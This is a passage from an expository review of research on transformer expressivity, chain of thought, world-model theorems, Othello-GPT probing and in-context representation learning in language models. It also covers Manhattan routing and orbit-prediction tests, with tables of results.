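The limit holds only when a layer receives the same hidden states for the question with and without the prefix. Once the prefix has changed the first layer's output, the second layer receives different hidden states and may attend to different words. Petrov and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their first version that prompts "cannot learn novel tasks that require new attention patterns", but softened this to "may not be able to" in the later version that Genewein and colleagues quote.

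The same paper also has a result in favour of prompts. If a model has a vocabulary of V tokens, reads one token from the user and replies with one, there are Vⱽ possible rules for choosing a reply to each input. An instruction of one ordinary token can select at most V of these rules, so with a vocabulary of three tokens it can select at most three of the 27. Petrov and colleagues showed how to build a transformer in which a single soft token can select any of the 27. The same team later published *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (2024). A universal approximator is a system that can match any function in a broad class as closely as one likes.

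These results are compatible because they concern different weights. A network's weights can be chosen so that a prompt controls it completely, but for an existing model with fixed weights, there may be no prompt that works, even for a tiny task. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) gives an example for a one-layer transformer. The task consists of two examples that share a token, and under mild assumptions about the weights, no soft prompt of any length gets both right.

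### Five cups

A description of a changing world also has to be kept up to date. For example, in one puzzle, a key, a coin, a ring, a bean and a button are under five cups in a row. Someone calls out a long series of swaps, such as "first and second" or "second and fifth", and the solver has to say where each object is at the end.

A person would do this one swap at a time. A transformer that has to answer immediately instead processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel, and each token passes through the same fixed number of layers. A longer list of swaps therefore gives it more tokens to process but no more layers.

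Theorists describe such computation with a class of problems called TC⁰. Circuits of a fixed depth can solve these problems using simple components that can take a majority vote, with the number of components growing only moderately with the input. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from earlier proofs that a transformer without written steps can solve only problems in TC⁰. The cups are an example of a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them. This one has 120 states, one for each way to arrange five objects. Most theorists believe that the cup problem is outside TC⁰ when the list can be any length, but nobody has proved it. Work by the computer scientist David Barrington in the 1980s implies that five is the smallest number of cups for which the problem is this hard.

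Writing out the new arrangement after each swap changes this, because the model then needs only the latest arrangement and the next swap, so each step takes a small, fixed amount of work. Merrill and Sabharwal call these written steps a chain of thought, and show that what a transformer can compute depends on how many steps it may write. In the table, n is the length of the input.

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
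|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC⁰, so probably not the cups |
| About log n | Little more than with none |
| In proportion to n | Any finite automaton, including the cups |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems in P, which an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The proof compares a transformer with a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time. A suitable transformer can do in t written steps anything that a Turing machine can do in t steps. It writes one token for each step of the machine and uses attention to look up what earlier steps recorded. The main difficulty is making these look-ups exact. Attention produces averages, so the number 6 may appear as 6/10 at one position and 6/50 at another. Merrill and Sabharwal used an operation that transformers already contain to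 build a transformation that gives the same result for both forms of 6 and a different result for any other number.

A model that writes t steps on an input of n tokens cannot solve any problem that would take a Turing machine much more than t² + n² steps. Some problems therefore need many written steps. With the paper's method, checking whether one point in a network of one-way streets can be reached from another takes on the order of n² steps, or about a million for an input of 1,000 tokens. Running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical, according to the paper.

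The limits apply to standard transformers, but the abilities require a slightly modified design and attention that is spread equally over the selected tokens, with none on the rest. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Li and others proved that models that store numbers with finite precision can use written steps to solve serial problems that would otherwise need more and more layers. All of these proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. Even a model that can in principle write every arrangement correctly may make mistakes, which accumulate when later steps build on them.

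A transformer that answers immediately need not process the swaps in order. It could combine them in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. Ten rounds of this would cover 1,000 swaps, so a network with dozens of layers might have room for quite a long list before it reaches the limit on immediate answers. GPT-5.5 counted captured pieces better with thinking, as one would expect if written steps help, but the HalluWorld games were too short for the theorem to explain the difference.

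The model therefore doesn't need to do any state tracking if the prompt gives the final arrangement of the cups. It has to do all the tracking itself if the prompt instead gives the starting arrangement and a list of swaps, even though that prompt contains just as much information.

### A language model as part of a computer

A limited context also limits what a model can keep track of. A deterministic model that reads at most 4,096 tokens can be in only finitely many states, so it is a finite automaton, though an enormous one. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, proved that giving the model an outside memory it can read and write removes this limit.

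He used Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model from 2022, and didn't change its weights. The memory was a table of names and values. In each cycle, the software fetched a prompt from the memory, replaced any names from the table with their values and sent the prompt to the model. It then searched the reply for instructions like "set this name to this value", carried them out and fetched the next prompt.

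Schuurmans wrote prompts that made this system imitate a Turing machine called U₁₅,₂, which has 15 states and two symbols. U₁₅,₂ is universal, meaning that with the right starting tape it can carry out any computation a computer can. The memory holds the tape, the machine's position on it and the current state. In state A, for example, the machine leaves the symbol it reads unchanged and moves one cell to the right. It then goes into state B if the symbol was 0, or stays in A if it was 1.

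The proof works one cycle at a time. If the memory matches the Turing machine at the start of a cycle and the model replies correctly, the memory will also match at the end of the cycle, and therefore at the start of the next one. Only 29 different prompts can arise, since one of the 15 states ignores the symbol. Schuurmans sent all 29 to the model, with the software set to always choose the most likely token, and every reply was correct.

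However complicated the computation becomes, the model only has to answer these 29 questions, and it sees only one instruction and one symbol of the tape at a time. If the tape held a detailed simulation of a city, the picture of the city would be in the memory, and the model would still see only one symbol of it at each step. A lookup table with 29 entries could replace the model. The proof that the whole system can compute anything computable therefore doesn't establish anything about what the language model represents.

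The theorem also does not establish how reliable such a system would be. The 29 correct replies guarantee an endless run of correct ones only because the same prompt always produces the same reply. In normal use, prompts vary and software picks tokens partly at random. If each cycle had a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong, the system would have about a 37% chance of completing a thousand cycles without an error.

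Schuurmans called the model's behaviour "brittle". Some of the models he tried failed, and the prompts took effort to get right. Flan-U-PaLM could follow statements of the form "if this, then that", but he could not get it to handle "if this, then that, otherwise something else" reliably, which also kept him from using a smaller universal machine. Newer models are much better at following code, so these difficulties are probably out of date, but they show that a system can be universal and still be far from competent at everyday tasks.

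Universality means that some program, written on the starting tape, would make the system maintain an accurate and consistent model of, say, a hospital's patients. It doesn't provide a way to find that program, so someone still has to write it.

In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), Schuurmans and two colleagues point out that the earlier work needed software outside the model to manage its exchange with the memory, which weakens the result. They argue that universality doesn't require outside memory, though such memory has undoubted practical benefits.

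### Competent agents and their models of the world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that is good at a wide enough range of long tasks must contain a model of the world. For such agents, this rules out the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent machine could react to what it senses without representing anything.

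The theorem assumes an agent in a world with a finite number of states. The agent can see the current state completely and can get from any state to any other, and the rules never change. For each state s and action a, there is a fixed probability P that the next state will be s′. These probabilities are the world model. The agent is a policy, a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and gives the next action. Goals can consist of up to n sub-goals in a row, and can offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The agent need not be perfect, but for every goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

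Given such an agent, Richens and colleagues can compute an estimate P̂ of every probability P from the policy alone, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.5 and the agent achieves 90% of the best possible success rate on goals with 101 sub-goals, the estimate is within 0.075 of the truth. If the agent achieves only 10% of the best possible success rate, but on goals with 1,001 sub-goals, the estimate is within 0.071. So even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it sometimes succeeds at long enough tasks.

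The estimate comes from offering the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose that pushing a stiff door opens it 70% of the time, and the agent will push it 100 times. It can aim for the door to open at most r times, or more than r times. When r is 10, a competent agent chooses the second goal, since the door will almost certainly open more than 10 times. When r is 95, it chooses the first. As r increases, the agent switches at about 70, because the first goal then becomes the more likely one. Someone who had never seen the door could work out the 70% from the switching point. An imperfect agent switches at a less exact point, which is why the estimate has some error.

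To estimate any one probability, the procedure only needs the agent to be good at about n of these either-or goals. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random world of 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the estimates were still good on average and improved as the agents mastered longer goals.

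A short-sighted agent, which only has to bring about a result with its next action, can choose perfectly without its policy revealing anything about the probabilities. It needs to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to work. The model can also miss rare events. If something happens 1% of the time, then with n at 101 and an agent that achieves 90% of the best success rate, the permitted error is about 1.5 percentage points, which is larger than the probability itself.

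The theorem applies regardless of how the agent became competent. Richens and colleagues remark that the risk of death could force an animal to solve such tasks at the first attempt, and therefore to have a world model. If a language model became equally competent through training on text, it would also have a world model, and the survival argument would be wrong about it. Whether any language model is that competent has to be measured.

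The theorem also does not show that an agent uses its world model, for example to plan. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes one. Their proof also requires the agent to see the whole state of its world, and a language model reading a terminal sees only part of it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims in its title to remove that requirement.

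### Whose model is it?

The policy in the theorem could belong to a language model together with its tools. Suppose an agent consists of a language model and an accurate simulator. Whenever the agent has to choose between two goals, the language model queries the simulator and picks the goal that is more likely to be achieved. This combination could easily meet the theorem's conditions, and anyone who observed its choices could recover an excellent model of the world. But the probabilities would all come from the simulator, and the language model might do no better than chance without it.

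One can instead treat the language model alone as the agent and the simulator as part of the world. The theorem's conditions are then harder for the language model to meet, because some of the goals require a particular action immediately, leaving no time to consult the simulator. A language model that depends on the simulator would fail at these goals, so the theorem wouldn't apply to it.

Schuurmans's system is an extreme case. With the right program, it could in principle be a very capable agent, and its world model would be on the tape. The theorem would apply to the whole system, even though the language model inside it only answers 29 questions. Clark and Chalmers could say that the whole system has a picture of the world, as with Otto and his notebook.

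Whether the picture is in the language model or only in the tool matters in practice when the tool doesn't cover the situation. Suppose someone adds a conveyor belt to a warehouse and the simulator leaves it out. An agent whose knowledge of the warehouse is all in the simulator will be unable to account for the belt, while one whose language model also has a picture of the warehouse might detect that something is wrong.

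Because the recovery procedure needs only the agent's choices, it could help to tell these cases apart. A researcher could offer the same either-or goals to the language model alone and then to the language model with its simulator, and compare the probabilities recovered from each. The researcher could also give the simulator one wrong probability, say 40% for the door that opens 70% of the time. If the combined agent's switching point moved from 70 to 40, its belief about the door came from the tool. However, the procedure has so far worked on a world with 20 states, and a real task would have far too many to go through one by one.

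## Tests of the picture a model already holds

An outside tool's job depends on what the model can do without it. If a model doesn't track a chess position, the tool has to supply the whole position at every move. If the model gets only some squares wrong, or has the position right but doesn't use it to answer a new kind of question, the tool's job is smaller and somewhat different. Researchers have investigated what models can do on their own by reading hidden states, altering them, and comparing a model's answers to related questions. The most thorough tests use small networks that researchers trained on board games, street directions or orbits, because researchers then know the true state at every step.

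### Reading a hidden state

To test whether a network tracks a board, a researcher can train a probe on the network's hidden states. The researcher runs the network on many games, saves its hidden state after each move, and pairs each state with the true content of a square. A linear probe computes a score each for black, white and empty by multiplying each number in the hidden state by a weight and adding up the results. Its answer is the option with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights until the probe's answers fit the true contents, and the researcher then tests the probe on hidden states that weren't used in training. A nonlinear probe is a small network that can pick up more complicated patterns.

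*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a nonlinear probe may itself be computing the board. The moves of a game determine the board, so a hidden state that only copied the moves would contain everything the probe needs to work it out. Researchers guard against this by running the same probe on an untrained network, or by using a linear probe, which can compute much less.

Even a fact the network has computed may play no part in its answers. In *Muddles about models*, Gary Marcus quotes an email from the computer scientist Ernie Davis about a study that read the positions of cities from a language model's hidden states. The resulting map put a fair number of North American cities in the middle of the Atlantic. Davis asked whether the model would give the distance shown on the map if someone asked how far one of these cities was from a correctly placed one. He bet heavily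 that it wouldn't. If he was right, the map was an inert representation, which the model didn't use to answer such questions.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show whose disc is on each square.

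*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a transformer with eight layers and about 25 million weights, trained on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The training data listed only the squares played, without the board or the rules. On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened on square C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

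The linear probes did badly, with an error rate of at least 20.4%. The best nonlinear probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network got about 26% wrong. Training had therefore made the board much easier to read.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the network used the board. They chose a square, such as one holding a white disc, and gradually adjusted the hidden state until the probe classified the disc as black. They repeated the edit in each later layer, because those layers could otherwise pick up the old colour from earlier hidden states. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each missing or illegal move as an error. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12.

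In a second set of a thousand positions, no legal game could reach the altered boards, so the network can't have memorised moves for them. The edits reduced the errors from 2.59 to 0.06, which is strong evidence that the network's predictions depend on the board in its hidden states.

A linear probe also works if each square is labelled "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, as *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed. The trapping rule is the same for both players, so a network that codes the board this way can use one rule for every turn. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measured the accuracy of such a probe at 99%, but someone who knew the moves and ignored every change of colour would also get many squares right. The probe closed 92% of the gap between that crude board and the true one. A linear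 probe could not have computed the changes of colour from a copied list of moves, so the network must have computed most of them.

### A board built from local rules

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report on LessWrong, examined how the network works out the state of the board and found many small rules, each covering a few squares. One rule, in the first two layers, applies when someone has just played A4 and the next two squares in that line, B4 and C4, are occupied. It pushes the network's estimate for B4, C4 and D4 towards the opponent's colour. The resulting estimate is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct it.

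Other rules use the state of the board to work out which moves are legal. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal in Othello. For 75.2% of them, the authors found individual units in three of the later layers that respond to the pattern with very few mistakes. Switching off a unit in the middle layers lowered the probability of the matching move by only 1.5% on average, so the network doesn't seem to rely heavily on any one of them. Their best guess was that the network has a large collection of independent rules for Othello and no compact procedure, though they could not rule out that it has both.

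Commenters questioned whether these are really alternatives. A short program that checks every square in turn would look like a mass of unrelated checks if a machine did them all at once. The obvious way to work out the board takes up to 60 steps, one for each move, but this network has only eight layers. It also can't build on the finished board from the previous move, because that board exists only in later layers, which earlier layers can't access. The network therefore needs some kind of shortcut, as with the five cups.

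The two accounts mostly describe different stages. The edits show that later layers use a board, and the local rules describe how earlier layers build it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) includes both, describing a network that first updates its board and then uses it to predict moves. The accounts differ in what they predict for unusual positions. A network that applied the actual rules of Othello would be right on every board, whereas a collection of local rules could fail on any board that its rules don't cover. Such failures might explain the remaining 0.01% of illegal moves, according to the interim report, but this had not been checked.

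### Merging and separating

Probes and edits require access to a network's hidden states. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) devised a test that needs only the network's predictions.

Suppose a door starts shut. Someone can open it when it is shut, shut it when it is open, or knock at any time, which changes nothing. The sequences "open, shut" and "knock, knock" both leave the door shut, so whatever may follow one may also follow the other. A model that accepts "open" after the first but rejects it after the second has failed to merge two histories that lead to the same state. The sequence "open, knock" leaves the door open, so "shut" may follow it, but "shut" may not follow "knock, knock". A model that accepts "shut" after both has failed to separate two states.

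Both tests are necessary. A model that accepted everything at all times would merge perfectly and separate nothing.

One further step is enough to distinguish the two states in the door example, but larger worlds can require many. Vafa and colleagues imagined a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each holding 1,000 discs, in which play continues until the board is full. A model that picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are rarely full. It would score very well on a count of legal moves despite ignoring the game. Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations, up to the point where one is legal from one state but not from the other.

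### A map of Manhattan

They applied the tests to transformers trained on directions through Manhattan, using the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and the turns between them, such as north or south-east. One transformer learned from the shortest routes, another from the shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from random wandering. The largest had 1.5 billion weights. All three gave valid routes between new pairs of places at least 96% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the transformer trained on the shortest routes were the shortest possible.

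For the detours in the last two columns, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with another legal turn from which it could still reach the destination. All figures are percentages.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Intersection read by probe | Same-state routes merged | Differences between states found | Routes valid, 10% detours | Routes valid, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
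| Shortest | 100 | 91 | 10 | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Shortest, altered distances | 100 | 92 | 5 | 24 | 3 | 0 |
| Random wandering | 100 | 99 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 74 |

The first two models score well in the columns for legal turns and probes and poorly in all the others. Even a 1% chance of a detour at each turn reduced the first model's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%. A probe could usually recover the taxi's location, but the model often failed to continue sensibly from there.

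Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by the third model's routes. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added a new one only when a route required it. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have to be flyovers. To test whether occasional errors could have caused this, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real Manhattan.

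However, the model that produced the impossible map also handled detours best. Even with half of its turns replaced at random, 97% of its routes were valid. A model can evidently do a demanding task well enough with an incoherent picture of the world.

The merging score is also strict, because a pair of routes fails if the model wrongly treats even one continuation differently after the two routes. The models trained on shortest routes also had little reason to learn which turns off the shortest route are legal. The test counts a turn as accepted only if the model gives it a probability above 1%, so some of these models' failures may reflect a learned bias toward short routes rather than a faulty map. Vafa and colleagues did try other thresholds and acceptance rules.

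Training data made a similar difference in Othello. The network trained on random games did well on merging and separating and played almost perfectly after detours. A network trained on championship games did badly on both tests and failed at the first detour. The network built from local rules was also trained on random games, so its rules can't be too haphazard.

### Orbits without gravity

In their next study, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network applies its picture of the world to a new task. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions were almost perfect. They then retrained it on a sample of the forces acting on planets. Newton's law gives the force from the two masses and the distance between them:

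F ∝ m₁m₂ / r².

The network predicted forces poorly, although a network that already worked with masses and distances should need few examples to learn this task. The researchers used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A simple method recovered Newton's law every time when it was given the true masses and positions.

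They also retrained several kinds of network to write out Othello boards. When a network got the board wrong, its board often allowed exactly the same moves as the true one. This suggests the network had learned what it needed to predict moves but lacked some other information about the board. Earlier training on Othello still helped with new questions about the board. The transformer identified which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that had never learned Othello.

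In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the orbit result to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each one a separate token. At the start of training, neighbouring intervals were no more related in the network than intervals on opposite sides of the solar system. The network never fully learned which intervals were close together, so it lacked the accurate distances it needed to work out gravity.

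Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary numerical coordinates and added some noise during training so that small errors would not build up. A network given a long stretch of the orbit learned to fit an ellipse to it, as Johannes Kepler did in the seventeenth century. A network given only the most recent positions could not fit a whole curve, and its hidden states came to represent forces, as in Newton's account.

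The original failure therefore doesn't show that prediction can never lead to Newton's law. But Liu and colleagues knew which law they were looking for when they chose how much of the past to give the network, and nobody can do that for every subject in a language model's training text. Their ellipse-fitting network also complicates the idea of a single correct picture, because it describes orbits coherently but would presumably fail a test on forces.

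### Large language models

It is uncertain how much of this applies to the models people use. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar features of the board, so the original result does not depend on one small design. But these models learned a single game with fixed rules from a huge number of examples. The AI researcher Andrew Ng took the Othello work as support for the claim that "LLMs build world models". *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the edits show the model has learned a representation of the board and uses it when predicting moves, but argues that calling this a world model does not justify a broader claim about understanding.

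Outside researchers can't read or edit the hidden states of most leading commercial models, so they have to compare the models' answers. Vafa and colleagues ran their merging test on older language models in 2024, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the full arrangement. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it treated them alike only 21% of the time. The best of the eight models, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion weights, did so 53% of the time.

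Their orbit study included a small trial of three 2025 models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each was given a planet's positions with ten values of the force and had to fill in the rest. The models weren't told that the values were forces. Most results were poor, even though the training data for all three surely covered Newton's law many times. The models may have learned the law but failed to recognise that it applied.

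Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, studied the errors of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Errors are a useful test, since two correct answers may agree simply because both are correct. If a model's picture of the world wrongly places a town on the coast, the model should give matching wrong answers about the town's beaches, its harbour and the route to the sea. Wolfram and Schein found that GPT-4o made the same mistakes across different phrasings and languages, but often gave inconsistent answers to substantially different questions that relied on the same information. GPT-4o was therefore not just reacting to particular words, but its answers may not have come from a single picture of the world.

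*Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation* (2024) found that slight changes in wording could switch the answers of several models, including GPT-3 and Mistral-7B, from agreement to disagreement. GPT-4 Turbo was relatively consistent.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven much newer models on whether their probabilities fit together. Suppose a model reads a news source's past record and gives a 70% chance that the source is careful. It also says that a certain report is 90% likely to be true if the source is careful and 40% likely if it is careless. The chance that the report is true should then be

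0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75.

If the model answers 65% when asked directly, its answers contradict each other. Potash asked each question in a separate conversation, so that no model could adjust one answer to fit another.

On average, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed by 1.5 percentage points from the figures implied by its other answers, and Claude Opus 5.5's differed by 1.9. On the log-odds scale that Potash used, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers were about four times as far from the truth as from its own implied figures. Some of that error was unavoidable, because many of the records used words such as "usually" in place of numbers. The model apparently interpreted such words in its own consistent way across separate conversations. That consistency is some evidence of a shared picture, just as consistent mistakes are.

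Other models did worse, especially when the evidence was verbal and a claim depended on several linked facts. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the largest discrepancies in those cases. On problems without such linked facts, all seven models were nearly consistent when the records stated every number. Longer reasoning was not associated with greater consistency. The comparison covers only 90 items. Because all the evidence was in the prompt, it also doesn't measure how well the knowledge in the models' weights fits together.

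Potash also asked some questions in three wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were equally inconsistent on average, but GLM's discrepancies mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce them, while many of Gemini's persisted and asking again would not remove them. A scaffold could still detect such contradictions without knowing the right answer. They are a useful warning of error because, in every model, direct answers that strongly contradicted the implied figure were at least twice as far from the truth as those that closely matched it.

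## What a description in the prompt changes in hidden states and answers

Potash's test put all the evidence in the prompt but measured only the answers. Anyone can read the hidden states of open models, so researchers can also follow what happens between the prompt and the answer. They describe a small invented world, check whether the hidden states come to reflect it, and then ask a question that depends on it.

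### A grid made of ordinary words

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They moved repeatedly from one word to a random neighbour, recorded each word they reached, and gave the list to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, with no mention of a grid. In another version, they arranged the words in a ring and listed random pairs of neighbours.

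Park and colleagues averaged each word's hidden states over the last 50 tokens of the list and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. After a long enough list, the plot looked like the grid or ring in which the words had been arranged. In layer 6, "apple" and "orange" were still close together, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but by layer 26 they were almost on opposite sides of the ring, where the researchers had put them.

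To measure the change, they used a quantity called Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between the hidden states of neighbouring words:

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

In this formula, hᵢ is the average hidden state of word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Suppose "apple", "car" and "bird" stand in a row in that order, and each hidden state is a single number. At first "apple" is at 0, "car" at 5 and "bird" at 1. Counting each neighbouring pair once, the energy is 5² + 4² = 41. If reading the list moves the three words to 0, 1 and 2, in the same order, the energy falls to 1² + 1² = 2.

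The energy would also be low if the hidden states for different words had become identical, because the distances between them would be zero. Park and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement after rescaling the hidden states to a fixed spread, and got similar but noisier results.

As the list grew, the energy fell, reaching its lowest point shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly, as expected if the model needs the map to predict the next word. But a model could also predict the next word without a map, by looking up which words had appeared next to the current one earlier in the list. Park and colleagues compared the model's progress with a formula for this kind of copying, and the two curves had different shapes. That is weak evidence against copying, because a model that copied imperfectly wouldn't fit the formula either. On hexagonal layouts, the model generally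 did worse than the formula.

In a more informative experiment, Park and colleagues took the hidden state of the last word in the list and moved it along the two main directions to match a different word's position. On the grid, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the new position 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the edit. On the ring, the rate was 61%, compared with 20%. Editing three directions instead of two raised the success rates to 68% on the grid and 77% on the ring. The map therefore affects the next word, though Park and colleagues call their method rudimentary and say it does not fully explain the predictions.

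They also tested words that already have an order, by shuffling the days of the week around a ring and listing pairs of neighbours from the new arrangement in the prompt. The two main directions in the hidden states still showed the ordinary week, while the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. As the list grew, the model's predictions shifted from the ordinary order to the new one, even though the ordinary order remained stronger in the hidden states.

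### The same map in a different task

Continuing a list is very close to what language models do in training. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model can use such a map for anything else. They tested open models, Google's Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 with 13 billion. They placed the words on grids or lines of 16 or 25 points. The models generally formed maps of these layouts, although in a few cases the map got worse again as the list grew longer.

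Lepori and colleagues divided the energy by the same sum over all pairs of words, which deals with the problem of identical hidden states. In the three-word example, this ratio falls from 41/42, or 0.98, to 2/6, or 0.33.

The first test only delayed the prediction. In one version, the list began the model's own reply, so the model could continue it immediately. In the other, the list was in the user's message, along with an instruction to give the next word. A few tokens, including the markers that end the user's turn and open the model's, then came between the list and the answer. Across 1,000 random arrangements of the words, the models reliably gave a valid next word when they could continue the list immediately, but struggled when the prediction was delayed.

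Despite the delay, the map was about as good by both of the paper's measures when the list was in the user's message, and perhaps slightly better. Longer lists did not help either. After only a few intervening tokens, the model could have the map without using it.

In the second test, which Lepori and colleagues call adaptive world modeling, the model must work out a rule from the words' positions. It reads the list and then several pairs of words that follow the same rule, for example that the second word is two rows below the first. It must then complete a new pair. The words are placed at random, so their meanings give no clue to the answer. In some trials the rule is one step down, and the larger grid also has a rule of two steps down and one across.

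All four models struggled. Their best results were on the four-by-four grid, where they got about 40% right with the one-step and two-step rules.

Even 40% is less impressive than it looks, because with a one-step rule the correct answer is always a neighbour of the given word, and the two have usually appeared side by side in the list. A model that picked one of the word's neighbours at random would be right 33.3% of the time on the four-by-four grid and 31.2% on the five-by-five grid. On the lines, where most words have only two neighbours, it would be right 53.3% or 52.1% of the time, depending on the line's length.

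Guessing a neighbour never works for the two-step rule, but a model could get a third of the answers right by elimination. The four-by-four grid has only eight pairs of words that are two rows apart, and each of the 16 words belongs to exactly one pair. The six example pairs use 12 words and the question uses another, so the answer must be one of the remaining three. Lepori and colleagues do not report this baseline, and it is unclear whether any model used elimination. But because elimination could account for most of the 40% accuracy, that result is weak evidence that the models used a map.

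### Stating the coordinates

A model with a perfect map could still fail this test because it can't work out rules from examples. To check this, Lepori and colleagues put each word's coordinates in the prompt. The models did much better, and some got more than 75% right on the four-by-four grid with both rules, so most of the difficulty was in turning the list into a usable map.

The hidden states of the words in the example pairs reflected the grid less faithfully than those of the same words in the list. The model represented the grid while reading the list, but this representation had weakened by the time the model reached the examples, where the task required it.

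Another possibility is that the models didn't connect the examples to the list. To make the connection clearer, Lepori and colleagues tested a version of the prompt with three rounds of list and examples, all using the same grid and rule, before the question, but the models still performed poorly.

They conclude that the learned maps are largely inert, but that this depends on the context. Park and colleagues could change the model's next word by editing a map of the same kind, so the model uses the map when it continues a list, but apparently not when it has to apply a rule.

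"Apparently" is necessary because Lepori and colleagues didn't edit the hidden states. They found poor answers, a good map in the list and a weaker one in the examples, and inferred that the model wasn't using the map. The results would look much the same if the map had some influence, but too little to produce the right answer.

The order of the layers may explain part of this. If a map of the grid forms in the later layers, the early layers can't use it when the same word appears again in an example, just as the Othello network couldn't reuse its finished board. Lepori and colleagues suggest that training, or direct changes to the hidden states, might make the map available to earlier layers, but have not tested this.

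The comparison with stated coordinates is the most useful result for anyone writing a prompt. As with the five cups, a list of moves and a table of positions can contain the same information, but the table saves the model a step it often fails to complete. On the grid, even a model that does the tracking may not benefit from it.

### Reasoning models and the grid

A model that writes out its working can also use the list by writing down which words are neighbours, drawing the grid as text, and reading the answer from it, as one of Marcello's readers suggested with his whiteboard. Lepori and colleagues gave the rule test to four reasoning models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. Each received a list of 1,500 tokens for a grid, or 1,500 pairs of neighbours for a line.

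Many of them did markedly better than the open models on the lines, but their accuracy collapsed on the grids. The lists were long enough for a simple program to reconstruct the whole grid. A five-by-five grid has only 40 links between neighbours, so a 1,500-step walk crosses each one dozens of times on average.

The rule wasn't too hard either, since both Gemini models got almost everything right when the prompt stated the coordinates. When Lepori and colleagues instead asked what structure lay behind a list, the models usually, but not always, mentioned a grid of the right size. The marking was lenient because it didn't check whether the models could say where each word was. Telling the models the size of the grid, and that the examples linked one position to another, improved their results on the rule test but didn't make them perfect.

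Most of the reasoning models could name a valid next word after a delay, and did especially well on the grids. Like the open models, they were therefore better at continuing a list than at using its structure. Their hidden states are not public, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether they formed a complete map and failed to use it, or never formed one.

Writing out more reasoning did not always help. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning, the lowest setting available, generally made it perform worse. But Gemini 2.5 Flash often did much better with no reasoning at all, especially when it had to name the next word on a line. Lepori and colleagues speculate that faulty reasoning may keep the model from using a map in its hidden states.

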